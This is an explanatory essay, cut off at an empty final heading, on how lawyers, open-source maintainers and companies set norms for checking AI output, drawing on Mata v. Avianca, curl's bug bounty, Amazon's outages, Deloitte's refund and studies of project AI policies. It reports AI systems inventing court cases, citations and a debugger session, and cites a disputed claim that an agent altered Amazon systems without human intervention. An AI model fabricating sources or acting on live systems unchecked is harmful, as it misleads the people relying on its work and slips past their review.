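# How professional communities form and spread norms about checking AI output

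## What counts as checking AI output, and how work was checked before

Programmers, lawyers, researchers and consultants now hand much of their drafting to AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose output is fluent but sometimes wrong. Each profession is still settling how much of that output someone must check before using it or passing it on. "Checking" can mean very different amounts of work. A lawyer who says she checked the citations in a draft brief before filing it may have read every cited case, or may only have confirmed in a legal database that each one exists.

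### Four levels of checking

The lawyer who used only the database has established existence, meaning that there is a decision with that name, from that court, on that date. Reading the decision establishes accuracy, which means that the court held what the brief says it held. Somebody also has to judge whether the citation is fit for its purpose, because a higher court may have overturned the decision since, or it may come from a court whose rulings carry no weight in the court hearing the case. And a lawyer who will face a judge's questions needs to understand the decision well enough to explain why it helps her client without consulting the AI again.

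Much the same checks apply to code. A programmer can confirm that the outside packages an AI-written program relies on exist, since models sometimes name packages that nobody has published. She can run the program to see whether it works as described. Checking fitness means asking whether the change belongs in this project, given what is already there and who will have to maintain it. Understanding means being able to explain why the code works and what would break if someone changed it.

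One level of checking doesn't always depend on the ones before it. A programmer can run every test successfully without understanding a line of the code, and an expert can often see that a proposal is unfit before looking at the details. But each level does tend to take more effort than the last. Looking up a case takes seconds, while reading it may take an hour.

Understanding is also the only one of the four that describes the person rather than the work. Two people can submit identical files even if only one of them could repair the file a month later. This makes some of the research harder to interpret. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 AI policies from open-source software projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. They counted a policy as demanding "high" human involvement if it required human review, understanding,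 testing or something similar. That category is workable for sorting documents by hand, but it groups a project that requires the tests to be run with one that requires the contributor to be able to explain the code.

### When checking becomes a norm

In *Norms in the Wild* (2017), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on the condition that they believe both that most of the people who matter to them follow it (an empirical expectation) and that most of those people think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). A lawyer who reads every case she cites because a wrong citation once embarrassed her, and who would carry on if all her colleagues stopped, has a private habit rather than a norm. Bicchieri calls the people who matter the "reference network". For a junior lawyer, they might be the partner she works for and the judges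 she appears before. For a volunteer programmer, they might be a handful of people on another continent whom he has never met.

The "ought" in the definition has to mean more than good advice. Bicchieri's friends may think that she ought to diet, but none of them would punish her for failing to. She contrasts this with someone who pays the person at the front of a queue to let him in, which makes everybody behind wait longer, so they feel entitled to object. Similarly, other people may think a programmer ought to check a script that only she will ever run, but they have a complaint only if she sends it to them for review unchecked, because that takes up their time.

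A verification norm is a shared expectation in a community about what people must check before they use AI output or pass it on, and about who must do the checking. A written policy makes such an expectation an explicit rule, for example in a software project's AI policy file or in a judge's standing order, which applies to every case before that judge. A community can have a written policy without the corresponding norm. Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), keeps the term "social norm" for informal rules, which people enforce, if at all, by gossip, open censure or ostracism. She describes a culture in which bribing officials is illegal and many individuals sincerely condemn it, yet bribery remains widespread and tolerated. Similarly, everyone may agree with an AI policy while few expect anyone else to comply.

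Checking seems especially vulnerable to this because it leaves so little trace. A finished brief looks the same whether or not its author opened the cases. Bicchieri notes that people sometimes claim to support a norm in public and deviate from it in private. When nobody can observe the behaviour, people must judge what their colleagues do largely from what those colleagues say and from the failures that come to light. Bicchieri argues that social norms govern situations in which each person is tempted to shirk, although everyone would gain if all complied. On her account, people who stop expecting enough others to comply go back to pursuing their own interests.

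To find out why a practice persists, researchers can ask people what they would do if most of their reference network behaved differently. *Norms in the Wild* recommends this question as a rough test, less precise than an experiment that changes people's expectations and measures how they then behave. The lawyer with the private habit would say that she would carry on as before. If her colleagues said that they would stop reading the cases if most others did, then their reading depends on the norm and is only as secure as their belief that others still do it.

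### How professionals checked work before AI

These communities already had ways of checking work before AI. Programmers had code review. In an open-source project, a contributor proposes a change as a pull request, and a maintainer, often a volunteer, decides whether to merge it into the project. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research, which found that review catches defects, spreads knowledge of the code, brings newcomers in, keeps a team aware of what its members are doing and gives it control over what enters the project. Review demands concentration, and reviewers have a limited amount of it. The size of a change, how widely it is scattered across files and how its author presents it all affect the reviewer's load and the defects she finds. In the paper's sample of projects on GitHub, a site that hosts code and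 its pull requests, about 14% of merged pull requests written by people had received no human review.

Lawyers relied more on the author. In United States federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law behind it. Her signature is a sign-off, meaning that a named person accepts responsibility for the work, whoever drafted it. The filing is then read by the judge and by opposing counsel, who has a strong incentive to look for faults.

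The editor of an academic journal sends a manuscript to a few researchers in the field, usually unpaid, who judge its methods, reasoning and importance. These peer reviewers seldom repeat the experiments, and few look up every reference.

Different people did the checking in code review, peer review and court filings signed by a lawyer, but in all three, experts mostly checked whether the work was sound and suitable, and took much of the rest on trust. A referee who recognised half the references in a paper had little reason to wonder whether the other half existed. This was a sensible use of limited time, because inventing a convincing judicial decision, with parties, a docket number and several pages of reasoning, used to take more work than finding a real one.

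### What changes when production is cheap

That trust depended on the assumption, which people had little need to state, that producing plausible work takes effort. In open source, according to Hora and colleagues, reviewers assumed that a change had a human author who understood it and that somebody could vouch for its origin. They also treated their own attention as scarce and expected the contributor's effort to justify it. Hora and colleagues argue that coding agents, AI systems that write, run and submit code with little human direction, strain all of these assumptions at once.

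The effort of writing a change used to limit how many changes arrived. It was also evidence about the contributor, since somebody who had spent a weekend on a change had probably learned how the surrounding code worked. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a change takes a contributor four hours to write and a maintainer half an hour to review. One contributor working full time then takes up an eighth of one maintainer's time. If an agent cuts the writing time to five minutes, the same four hours yield 48 changes, which need 24 hours of review, though each change may be no worse than before. Hora and colleagues cite estimates that put the adoption of agents in early 2026 at close to 30% across GitHub and 76% in new projects.

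A submission also now reveals less about how careful its sender was. Clean formatting, a confident explanation and a tidy list of tests were once modest signs of care, but a model can produce them whether or not anyone has checked the result. Maintainers complain of "AI slop", their term for low-quality AI output that people submit in bulk with little or no checking. Hora and colleagues describe it as plausible on the surface and worthless on inspection, so a maintainer has to inspect a submission to know whether it is slop. The worries that Agarwal and colleagues report from programmers' public writing include that this shifts the burden of review from the people who generate the code to the maintainers, and that developers will stop building the understanding that review used to require.

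Work that is easy to produce does little harm when it is also easy to check. If a program crashes as soon as someone runs it, a bad attempt wastes only a few seconds. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, made a similar distinction when it launched a test of factual reliability. It said that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might not work can be useful when coding a new feature. Accepting such attempts makes sense only when their faults are easy to notice.

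### Kinds of error, and how often models make them

The error that has drawn the most attention is the fabricated citation, a reference to a case, paper or quotation that does not exist. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, became widely known for filing several. The error is embarrassing and easy to catch by searching for the source.

An error is harder to catch when the draft cites a real source but misdescribes it. A cited case may be in the database, with the right page number, but the court decided the point the other way or mentioned it only in passing. Someone has to read the case to find the mistake. Just looking up the citation may even make matters worse, because finding the case reassures the person checking.

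A careful reader can miss a hidden fault in polished code. For example, a function that divides a bill equally and rounds each share to the nearest cent works when two people split ten dollars, but when three people do, each pays $3.33 and a cent goes missing. If the tests that came with the function all use amounts that divide evenly, they all pass, and a reviewer will notice the fault only if she understands the problem well enough to think of an untested case. Omissions are also hard to catch, because there is no wrong statement on the page to find. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, an OpenAI model released in November 2026, scored 14 points below its predecessor on a test of questions about software because it was more likely to leave out key facts.

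Artificial Analysis regularly measures factual errors and publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model it tests. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than declining or answering partially, out of all the questions it failed to answer correctly. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, and a rate of 50% does not mean that half of the model's answers are false. On 17 November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their maximum effort setting. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

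Someone deciding how hard to check needs a different number, the share of a model's answers that are wrong, which can be calculated from the published figures. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the remaining 42%, so it was wrong on about 5% of all questions, or 7% of those it answered. For the two Claude models in the table, a missing figure has to be calculated from the firm's net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, so it must have got about 65% right and 17% wrong.

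| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | about 13% |

The last column excludes partial answers. Claude Fable 5.2 gets the most questions right, but it guesses on more than half of those it misses. Its answers are still wrong less often than those of Opus 5.5 because it misses fewer questions. Argon's answers are the most reliable of the four, but it gets fewer than half of the questions right.

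The test measures what a model can recall without search tools or supplied documents, on questions selected to be difficult for leading models (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*), so these figures do not estimate how many citations in an ordinary brief are false. A system that can search a database of cases has an easier task. The figures are more useful for comparing models, and they show that a newer release does not always guess less. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the test. On the current version, GPT-6 Astra's rate is 50%, but that of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is 59%. Google's rate also rose, from 4% for Argon to 11% for Carbon, while its share of correct answers went up by ten points. The way developers and testers score models may be part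 of the cause. Artificial Analysis argues that tests which reward right answers and do not penalise wrong ones give models, and the companies training them, a reason to attempt every question.

Recall of facts is relevant to the lower levels of checking. Fitness for purpose is harder to measure, but a coding test called FrontierCode comes close by scoring AI-written changes on whether the maintainers of a real project would merge them. On the version that Artificial Analysis reported in late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 56%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 51%.

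## How public failures lead to new rules

When a colleague catches an error in AI output before the work goes out, the author corrects it and few people hear about it. The errors that lead to new rules have usually reached an outsider, such as a judge, client or customer. Four well-known cases, from a New York court, the open-source project curl, Amazon and the consulting firm Deloitte, differ in who found the error, who took the blame and how people responded.

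### The lawyer who asked ChatGPT

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the case, and one of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research the reply. It produced decisions that supported his client's case, but several of them did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief. LoDuca later told the judge that he had read it for style and had not looked up the cases.

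Neither lawyer had confirmed that the decisions existed. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, attributes this to their not realising that ChatGPT could invent legal authorities. Schwartz did ask ChatGPT whether one of the decisions, *Varghese*, was a real case, and the answer was yes. When he asked whether the others were fake, the answer was that they were also real and could be found in legal databases. These answers added almost no evidence that the cases existed, because they came from the same system as the citations and nobody had checked either against a database.

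Avianca's lawyers looked for the decisions and could not find them. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, and they filed text that ChatGPT had generated. In June 2023 he fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. Rodriguez recounts that the court punished them for failing to confirm their authorities and for trying to obscure where the fake cases had come from. Castel did not object to lawyers using AI.

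The first well-known rule came before the fine. At the end of May 2023, days after *Mata* reached the national press, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring a certificate from every lawyer appearing before him. The lawyer had to attest either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a human had checked the AI's text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. Starr told Reuters that he had started drafting the order at a conference where a panel demonstrated how AI systems invent cases, so *Mata* may have sped up the rule without being its origin. Rodriguez finds that fake citations in lawyers' filings have kept increasing despite the fine and the certificates.

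### The end of curl's bug bounty

*Mata* involved one bad brief, but the maintainers of curl received many bad reports. curl is a free program that moves data across the internet, and it runs on billions of devices. For six years its maintainers ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. By 2025 some people were submitting AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, examined one of these reports in the slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The function that supposedly contained the flaw was not in the code, and the crash did not happen. The report's evidence was an invented session in a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing as it runs.

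Anyone who tried the attack would have seen it fail. But reporters lost little by being wrong and could earn money by being right, so the maintainers ended up doing the checking. According to *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026), the share of valid reports fell from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty. Maintainers were therefore reading three to five times as many reports for each real flaw.

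Many reporters used pseudonyms and had never dealt with the curl project before, which made it hard to hold any of them responsible. In the notice that replaced the bounty, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project instead blamed the payments for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". Joshua Rogers, who himself uses AI to look for bugs, thought ending the payments was a great idea, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*. The payments stopped at the end of January 2026.

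It is hard to tell whether this worked, because reports dropped substantially in February but the project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a site for disclosing security flaws, to GitHub. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg acknowledged that the move might explain part of the drop. GitHub lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports marked as invalid, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a bounty.

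The reports then came back too, arriving at about twice the 2025 rate by April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The maintainers were confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. When someone on social media asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, answered that it had done nothing differently and that the tools had changed. If he is right, ending the bounty may have driven away people who sent speculative reports for money, but it doesn't explain why unpaid reports became better and more numerous.

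In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports of invented flaws in curl had practically disappeared since the spring, even though all of the hundreds of reports received in recent months involved AI. He rejected the advice to ignore reports involving AI, because some describe real vulnerabilities and leaving those unfixed would endanger users. In September, for instance, an Anthropic researcher using the company's OSS Scanner reported one of the worst flaws in curl for years. According to Stenberg, it could let a malicious server run code on the computer of someone uploading a file, though the conditions for this are difficult to meet. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks.

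The maintainers now mostly have to judge whether a real fault matters. In early November the same scanner sent curl a list of 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five of them. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the weakness it warned about. That 11% confirmation rate is below the 2026 average for reports to curl, although the project had also become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. Stenberg judged that the reports were of high quality but used the word "vulnerability" far too readily.

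Under the previous section's checks, these reports would usually pass on existence, often pass on accuracy, and fail on fitness. Judging fitness takes hours to days per issue, according to Stenberg's slides, and better reports take longer. Several people may also run the same tools and report the same flaw. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the network program HAProxy, has seen this too, according to etn.se's *New problem*.

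The surge in good reports led to more rules than the surge in bad ones. By May curl was receiving more than one security report a day, Stenberg wrote, four to five times the 2024 rate. The project refused all vulnerability reports in July so that its maintainers could rest. Stenberg's guide for reporters asks for a script that reproduces the problem and a short opening paragraph written by a human. He calls the paragraph a reality check, because someone who can't write it doesn't yet understand the flaw well enough. After a week in October with about ten new reports a day, the project moved all but the most serious flaws into public view, where outsiders could help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) attributed the change entirely to the volume of reports. He accepted that the change would give attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws.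 He also wrote in his weekly email that contributors could now have only two pull requests open at a time, whether or not they used AI.

### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon's case is less clear because the company disputes what went wrong. In December 2025 an outage hit a tool that customers of its cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), use to track spending. Two months later the Financial Times linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. According to The Stack, the newspaper quoted a senior Amazon employee as saying that engineers had let the agent fix an issue "without intervention" and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

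Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error. It said somebody had misconfigured a role, which is a set of permissions, and that this could have happened with any tool or none. The company had since introduced safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access" (production means the live systems that customers depend on). The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the review applied to an agent's access.

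The two accounts differ less than they seem to. An agent can only damage systems that someone has given it access to, and a second person's approval guards against a bad command whether an engineer or an agent issues it. Even if Amazon's explanation is entirely correct, the company still added a human check after an incident involving an AI tool.

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for about six hours. AI's role in them is hard to establish. Fortune (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reported that a document for an internal meeting had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that the reference had then disappeared. According to the Financial Times report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, wrote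 in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

The senior sign-off rule reported at Amazon has been repeated as an example of a company changing its sign-off rules after an AI failure. It would be the clearest example, but Amazon told Fortune that there was no such requirement. In its own statement, Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and that none had involved AI-written code. In the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said that it had fixed the problem and updated its guidance. The senior sign-off rule is therefore best left out of any list of rules that failures have produced, but the peer review and the new guidance can stay because Amazon itself announced them.

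Amazon's account still describes a failure to check, although it involves no AI-written code. The wiki page existed, and the tool may have reported it accurately, but the page no longer described the system. To catch the error, the engineer needed to know the page was out of date or ask someone who did.

In November 2026, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the company had revised its guidelines for engineers to put results for customers ahead of how much AI they use. The revision changes what Amazon rewards but adds no check on AI output. It may still affect checking, because an engineer whose employer counts AI use has a reason to accept the tool's suggestions without checking them.

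### Deloitte's refund

Deloitte's error was much like the one in *Mata*, but no individual had signed for the work as LoDuca had. Australia's employment department paid the firm about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, read the published report in 2025 and noticed a citation to a book he had never heard of, supposedly by a law professor at his own university. The book did not exist, and the report also cited other invented works and attributed a made-up quotation to a federal judge.

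Neither Deloitte nor the department caught any of the errors before publication. In October 2025 the firm agreed to give up the last instalment of its fee, and the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o in the work. The department said the review's substance and recommendations had not changed.

This defence is weaker than it appears. A reader who cannot inspect the system herself relies partly on the references to decide whether to believe the recommendations. If removing several of them would not change any conclusion, she may wonder what they were supporting.

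The firm was blamed and gave a refund. A refund settles one contract and may make consultants more careful, but it doesn't establish whether the consultant or the client must look up the references in the next report. The disclosure stated that the firm had used AI but not what anyone had checked.

### When a failure changes the rules

One explanation is that a rule follows when the failure is public, people can blame a named person, and the missing check is obvious. *Mata* meets all three conditions, which may be why the explanation sounds right, but the other cases fit it less well.

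| Failure | Public before the change? | Named person blamed? | Obvious missing check? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, 2023 | Yes | Two lawyers | Look up the cases | Individual judges' orders |
| False reports to curl, 2025 | Yes | No | Try the attack | Bounty ended |
| AWS outage, December 2025 | Apparently not | No | Disputed | Peer review for production access |
| Amazon shopping site, March 2026 | Yes, as an outage | No | Compare the advice with the current system | Internal guidance |
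| Deloitte report, 2025 | Yes | No, the firm | Look up the references | Partial refund, disclosure of AI use |

New rules don't seem to require publicity. Amazon's statement appeared a day after the newspaper's story and described the new safeguards as already in place, which suggests the company acted when few outsiders knew of the incident. New rules don't require a named culprit either, since only *Mata* had one. At curl, one reason for acting on the payments was that there was no one to hold responsible.

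Even together, the three conditions do not guarantee a new rule. *Mata* met all of them, but Rule 11, the federal rule under which Castel fined the lawyers, still has no provision specific to AI. Rodriguez argued in 2026 that it should. The federal appeals court covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed its own AI certificate in late 2023 and dropped the idea the following year. There is a respectable argument for leaving such rules alone, because they already require a reasonable inquiry, and that requirement covers a lawyer who cites a case without checking that it exists, whatever software she used. A community may see a failure, agree on what went wrong and conclude that it needs to enforce its existing rules more than it needs new ones.

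Another failure seems to have changed nothing. In May 2025 the White House published a report on children's health, and the news site NOTUS found that some of the studies it cited did not exist. Some of the report's links also contained a marker that ChatGPT attaches to sources. The report was at least as prominent as Deloitte's, and the same check was missing. Officials called the errors formatting issues, corrected them and stood by the findings, but announced no new requirement to check references.

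A better predictor may be whether the people who suffer from the failure also control the rule. curl's maintainers were spending their evenings on reports of invented flaws and could end the bounty themselves. Starr would have had to deal with fake cases in his own courtroom, and he could set conditions for lawyers who appeared there. Amending Rule 11, by contrast, takes a national committee and years of consultation. Amazon runs the systems that failed. The Australian department could recover some of its money because it was the customer, but nobody had bought the White House report, so its readers had no contract to enforce. This explanation fits the cases better than the one based on publicity and blame, but that is to be expected because the same cases suggested it. A fair test would need failures chosen without knowing whether new rules followed.

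A rule's effect also depends on whether people have to read it. Ending a bounty affects every would-be reporter, including those who never read the announcement, and a system that requires a second person's approval can refuse access without that approval. A written instruction has to reach the person or AI agent it is meant for. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, gave four coding agents problems to fix in open-source projects that had rules about AI. When the relevant rule was in a file that the agents did not load automatically, and nobody prompted them to open it, they did so in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%).

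### Failures that nobody catches

All of these accounts are limited to incidents that somebody caught. Avianca's lawyers had a client who stood to gain if the citations were wrong. Rudge happened to know the field well enough to be suspicious of a title. He might well have missed a misdescription of a real book's argument.

The public record overrepresents errors that are easy to notice. Suppose lawyers file 100 briefs that cite an invented case and 300 that misdescribe a real one. If opponents notice half of the invented cases but only one in twenty of the misdescribed ones, the record will show 50 briefs with invented cases and 15 with misdescribed ones. The rarer error will look more than three times as common. Judges who write rules in response to that record will tend to require proof that the cited cases exist, which lawyers can provide without reading them.

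Failures inside companies are even less likely to become public. Gizmodo repeated the Financial Times's claim that Kiro had caused an earlier incident, which went unnoticed outside AWS because it did not affect any service that customers use. Amazon says the claim of a second event affecting AWS is entirely false. Outsiders have no good way to tell who is right, and they would not have known about the claim if employees had not been willing to talk to a reporter.

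curl comes closest to escaping the problem, because its team assesses every report it accepts for review and aims to publish the invalid ones along with the rest. That is how anyone can tell that the valid share fell below one in twenty and later recovered. To get a similar figure for legal briefs or consultants' reports, somebody would have to take a sample that no one had complained about and check every reference in it.

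## What open-source projects require of AI-assisted contributions

curl is one of many open-source projects that have written rules about AI. Projects usually publish these rules alongside their code, so researchers can collect and compare hundreds of them. Most of the rules allow AI-written code, often on the condition that the person submitting it has understood and checked it.

### How many projects ban AI

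For their September 2026 study, Hora and colleagues started with the 2,000 active GitHub projects that had the most stars, a rough measure of popularity. They looked for policies in dedicated AI policy files, contributor guides, and the instruction files that coding agents read. Keyword searches produced several hundred candidates, which the researchers read to discard false matches, such as projects that mention AI because they build it. That left 245 projects with a policy. The researchers then added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel and the Apache Software Foundation, for a total of 281.

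Each of the three researchers classified a third of the policies on six points, such as whether contributors may submit AI-written code and whether they must disclose it. As a check, two of them independently classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 162 of 180 decisions (90%). Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, because each decision had only three or four possible answers.

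| Use of AI for | Permit or encourage | Forbid | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code contributions | 83.3% | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| Communication | 14.6% | 27.8% | 57.7% |
| Issues, bugs and security reports | 16.7% | 14.6% | 68.7% |

The search found an AI policy in only about one in eight of the 2,000 popular projects. The 42 projects that forbid AI-written code are about 2% of the total. Maintainers of projects without a policy may have no view on AI, or may deal with it case by case.

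Two other studies found a higher proportion of bans, about a fifth. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, classed 14 of 67 projects as prohibitionist. Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, counted 42 bans among 209 projects (coincidentally the same number Hora and colleagues found in a different sample). Neither team set out to measure how common bans are. Yang and colleagues followed links from one policy to the next to find rare kinds of rule, and Robles and German took about half of their projects from a volunteers' list on which 36% of projects ban AI.

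Some projects that allow AI also ban certain uses of it. Of the 40 projects that Yang and colleagues classed as accepting AI under conditions, 43% exclude some AI input altogether, such as pull requests written entirely by an AI or unverified security reports.

### The conditions for using AI

Of the policies that Hora and colleagues collected, 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, 48.8% require disclosure, and 43.4% make the human contributor accountable for the work. The other 56.6% do not mention accountability, but their maintainers may take it for granted.

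LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, lets contributors use any tool but requires them to read and review everything an AI has generated before asking anyone else to, and to be able to answer questions about it. gVisor, which isolates programs from the computer they run on, expects contributors to "embrace AI tools" and also requires human review. NetworkManager, which handles network connections on Linux, added a rule in August 2026 against large machine-generated changes that no human has reviewed line by line, according to It's FOSS's *AI Can No Longer Rampage Through Rust's Code Repo*.

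Many of these rules require contributors to understand the code they submit. Maintainers cannot confirm this by reading the code or running the tests, so they have to ask the contributor questions and judge the answers.

### Why the conversation has to stay human

This helps to explain why many projects accept AI-written code but forbid AI-written comments. Hora and colleagues found that 78 policies ban AI from discussions, code reviews and similar exchanges, about two-thirds of the policies that address communication. If a contributor pastes a maintainer's question into a chatbot and returns its answer, the maintainer learns nothing about the contributor, only what the chatbot can explain, and could have asked the chatbot directly with less trouble. Yang and colleagues quote the maintainers of typescript-eslint, a tool that finds mistakes in code, complaining of "effectively babysitting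 someone's Claude instance".

NumPy, Matplotlib and several other projects accept disclosed AI code but not AI-written bug descriptions. Robles and German explain that tests can separate working code from broken code, but a report of an imaginary bug looks real until somebody tries to reproduce it. Invented reports forced curl's maintainers to do that work.

Even accurate AI-written text can waste time. The typescript-eslint maintainers find that AI-written pull request descriptions often just restate the code changes. Reviewers need the description to explain the reason for the change, which the code may not reveal.

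These rules are hardest on people who have difficulty writing in English. Some projects make allowances. Directus, for example, lets contributors use AI to draft, refine or translate what they write. The exception makes sense in principle because a translation preserves the contributor's reasoning, which a generated answer would replace. But a maintainer can't easily tell whether a paragraph of fluent English was translated or generated.

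### The reasons projects give

To find out why projects adopt their rules, Robles and German had Claude Opus 4.7 fill in a form about each of the 209 policies, then verified every case by hand. They classed 34 projects as regulating AI, in addition to the 42 that ban it. The projects that simply permit AI gave no reasons for doing so.

| Reason given | Projects that ban AI (42) | Projects that regulate AI (34) |
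|---|---|---|
| Burden on maintainers | 34 (81%) | 30 (88%) |
| Code quality and correctness | 33 (79%) | 34 (100%) |
| Contributor must understand the work | not a separate category | 34 (100%) |
| Copyright and licensing | 24 (57%) | 9 (26%) |
| Contributor cannot certify authorship | 15 (36%) | not a separate category |
| Community trust or human dialogue | 15 (36%) | 14 (41%) |
| Contributors' learning | 14 (33%) | 12 (35%) |
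| Ethics of how companies build and run AI | 8 (19%) | not a separate category |

All 34 regulating projects cite both code quality and the contributor's understanding. The agreement on understanding partly reflects how the projects were classified. Robles and German describe regulation as accepting AI on the condition that the contributor shows understanding and takes responsibility, so a project that didn't ask for understanding would probably have been put in another group.

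Projects that ban AI and projects that regulate it complain about the burden on maintainers at similar rates, so that complaint alone does not explain their different policies. They differ more clearly on copyright. A model may reproduce code from its training data whose licence the project cannot accept, and testing will not reveal where the code came from. QEMU, which imitates one kind of computer on another, declines AI-generated contributions for this reason. The media player mpv accepts them if the submitter takes full responsibility and confirms that the licence allows it. The submitter usually knows no more than the maintainers about what the model was trained on, so mpv's rule shifts the legal risk to the submitter more than it reduces that risk.

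Robles and German found that, among projects that ban AI-assisted contributions, 18 do so mainly because of concerns about quality, 16 because of legal uncertainty and 8 because of ethical objections. They expect that some projects could lift their bans if AI output improves or the law becomes clearer, but that the ethical objections will last longer.

### Four policies compared

The Zig programming language has one of the strictest bans on AI use. The ban, in Zig's *Code of Conduct*, had three clauses when Willison (2026) quoted it at the end of April 2026, covering issues, pull requests and comments. It now has seven. Contributors may not submit AI-written code or prose, even if they paraphrase it. They may not use an AI to correct their spelling, translate their comments or find bugs, or share ideas from brainstorming with one. They also may not discuss using chatbots in the project's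 forums.

Loris Cro, who works for the foundation behind Zig, explained the ban in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026). Zig receives more pull requests than its core team can handle, and helping a newcomer fix a flawed one often takes longer than writing the change from scratch. The team helps anyway, betting that the newcomer will become a trusted regular. Cro accepts that someone could be a good contributor while using a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. But most LLM-based contributions to Zig were bad, and he thinks it irrational to bet on LLM users while plenty of other people want to contribute.

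This argument is good for a project with plenty of contributors but weaker for one that struggles to attract any. It also doesn't justify every clause, since correcting the spelling in a comment doesn't change how well its author understands the code. However, a rule without exceptions prevents arguments about where correction ends and rewriting begins.

The ban may have kept some useful code out of Zig. Bun, a program for running JavaScript, is written in Zig and owned by Anthropic. Its developers made their own copy of Zig compile Bun four times faster, but because of the ban, they did not plan to offer the change back. Willison added, however, that a Zig core contributor had explained why the team would have refused the change anyway.

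rust-analyzer, which helps code editors understand programs in the Rust language, takes a middle course. Its *AI Policy* allows AI tools but requires "a human in the loop who understands the work produced by AI". Contributors must explain their changes in their own words, and they may not copy an AI's replies to maintainers' questions. The project also bars agents that open pull requests on their own, and it keeps AI-written code away from issues that maintainers have marked as easy and supplied with instructions. LLVM has a similar restriction and explains that such issues exist to help newcomers learn the code.

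At the permissive end, gemini-voyager, a browser extension for Google's Gemini, tells contributors that they "do not need to fully understand every line of code" that an agent has generated. Plate, a toolkit for building text editors, welcomes "vibe-coded" pull requests, in which the author describes the desired result and an AI writes the code. It asks for the prompts or session logs if possible, which give reviewers some evidence of what the author wanted. Such policies are rare. Hora and colleagues found only nine that ask for medium or low human involvement.

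Yang and colleagues found that a project's field did not reliably predict its approach to AI, so the stakes may not fully explain these differences. The stakes do vary, since a fault in a programming language can affect every program written in it, while a fault in a browser extension affects only the people who install it. rust-analyzer's policy mentions the "foundational nature" of its projects.

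### The dispute over disclosure

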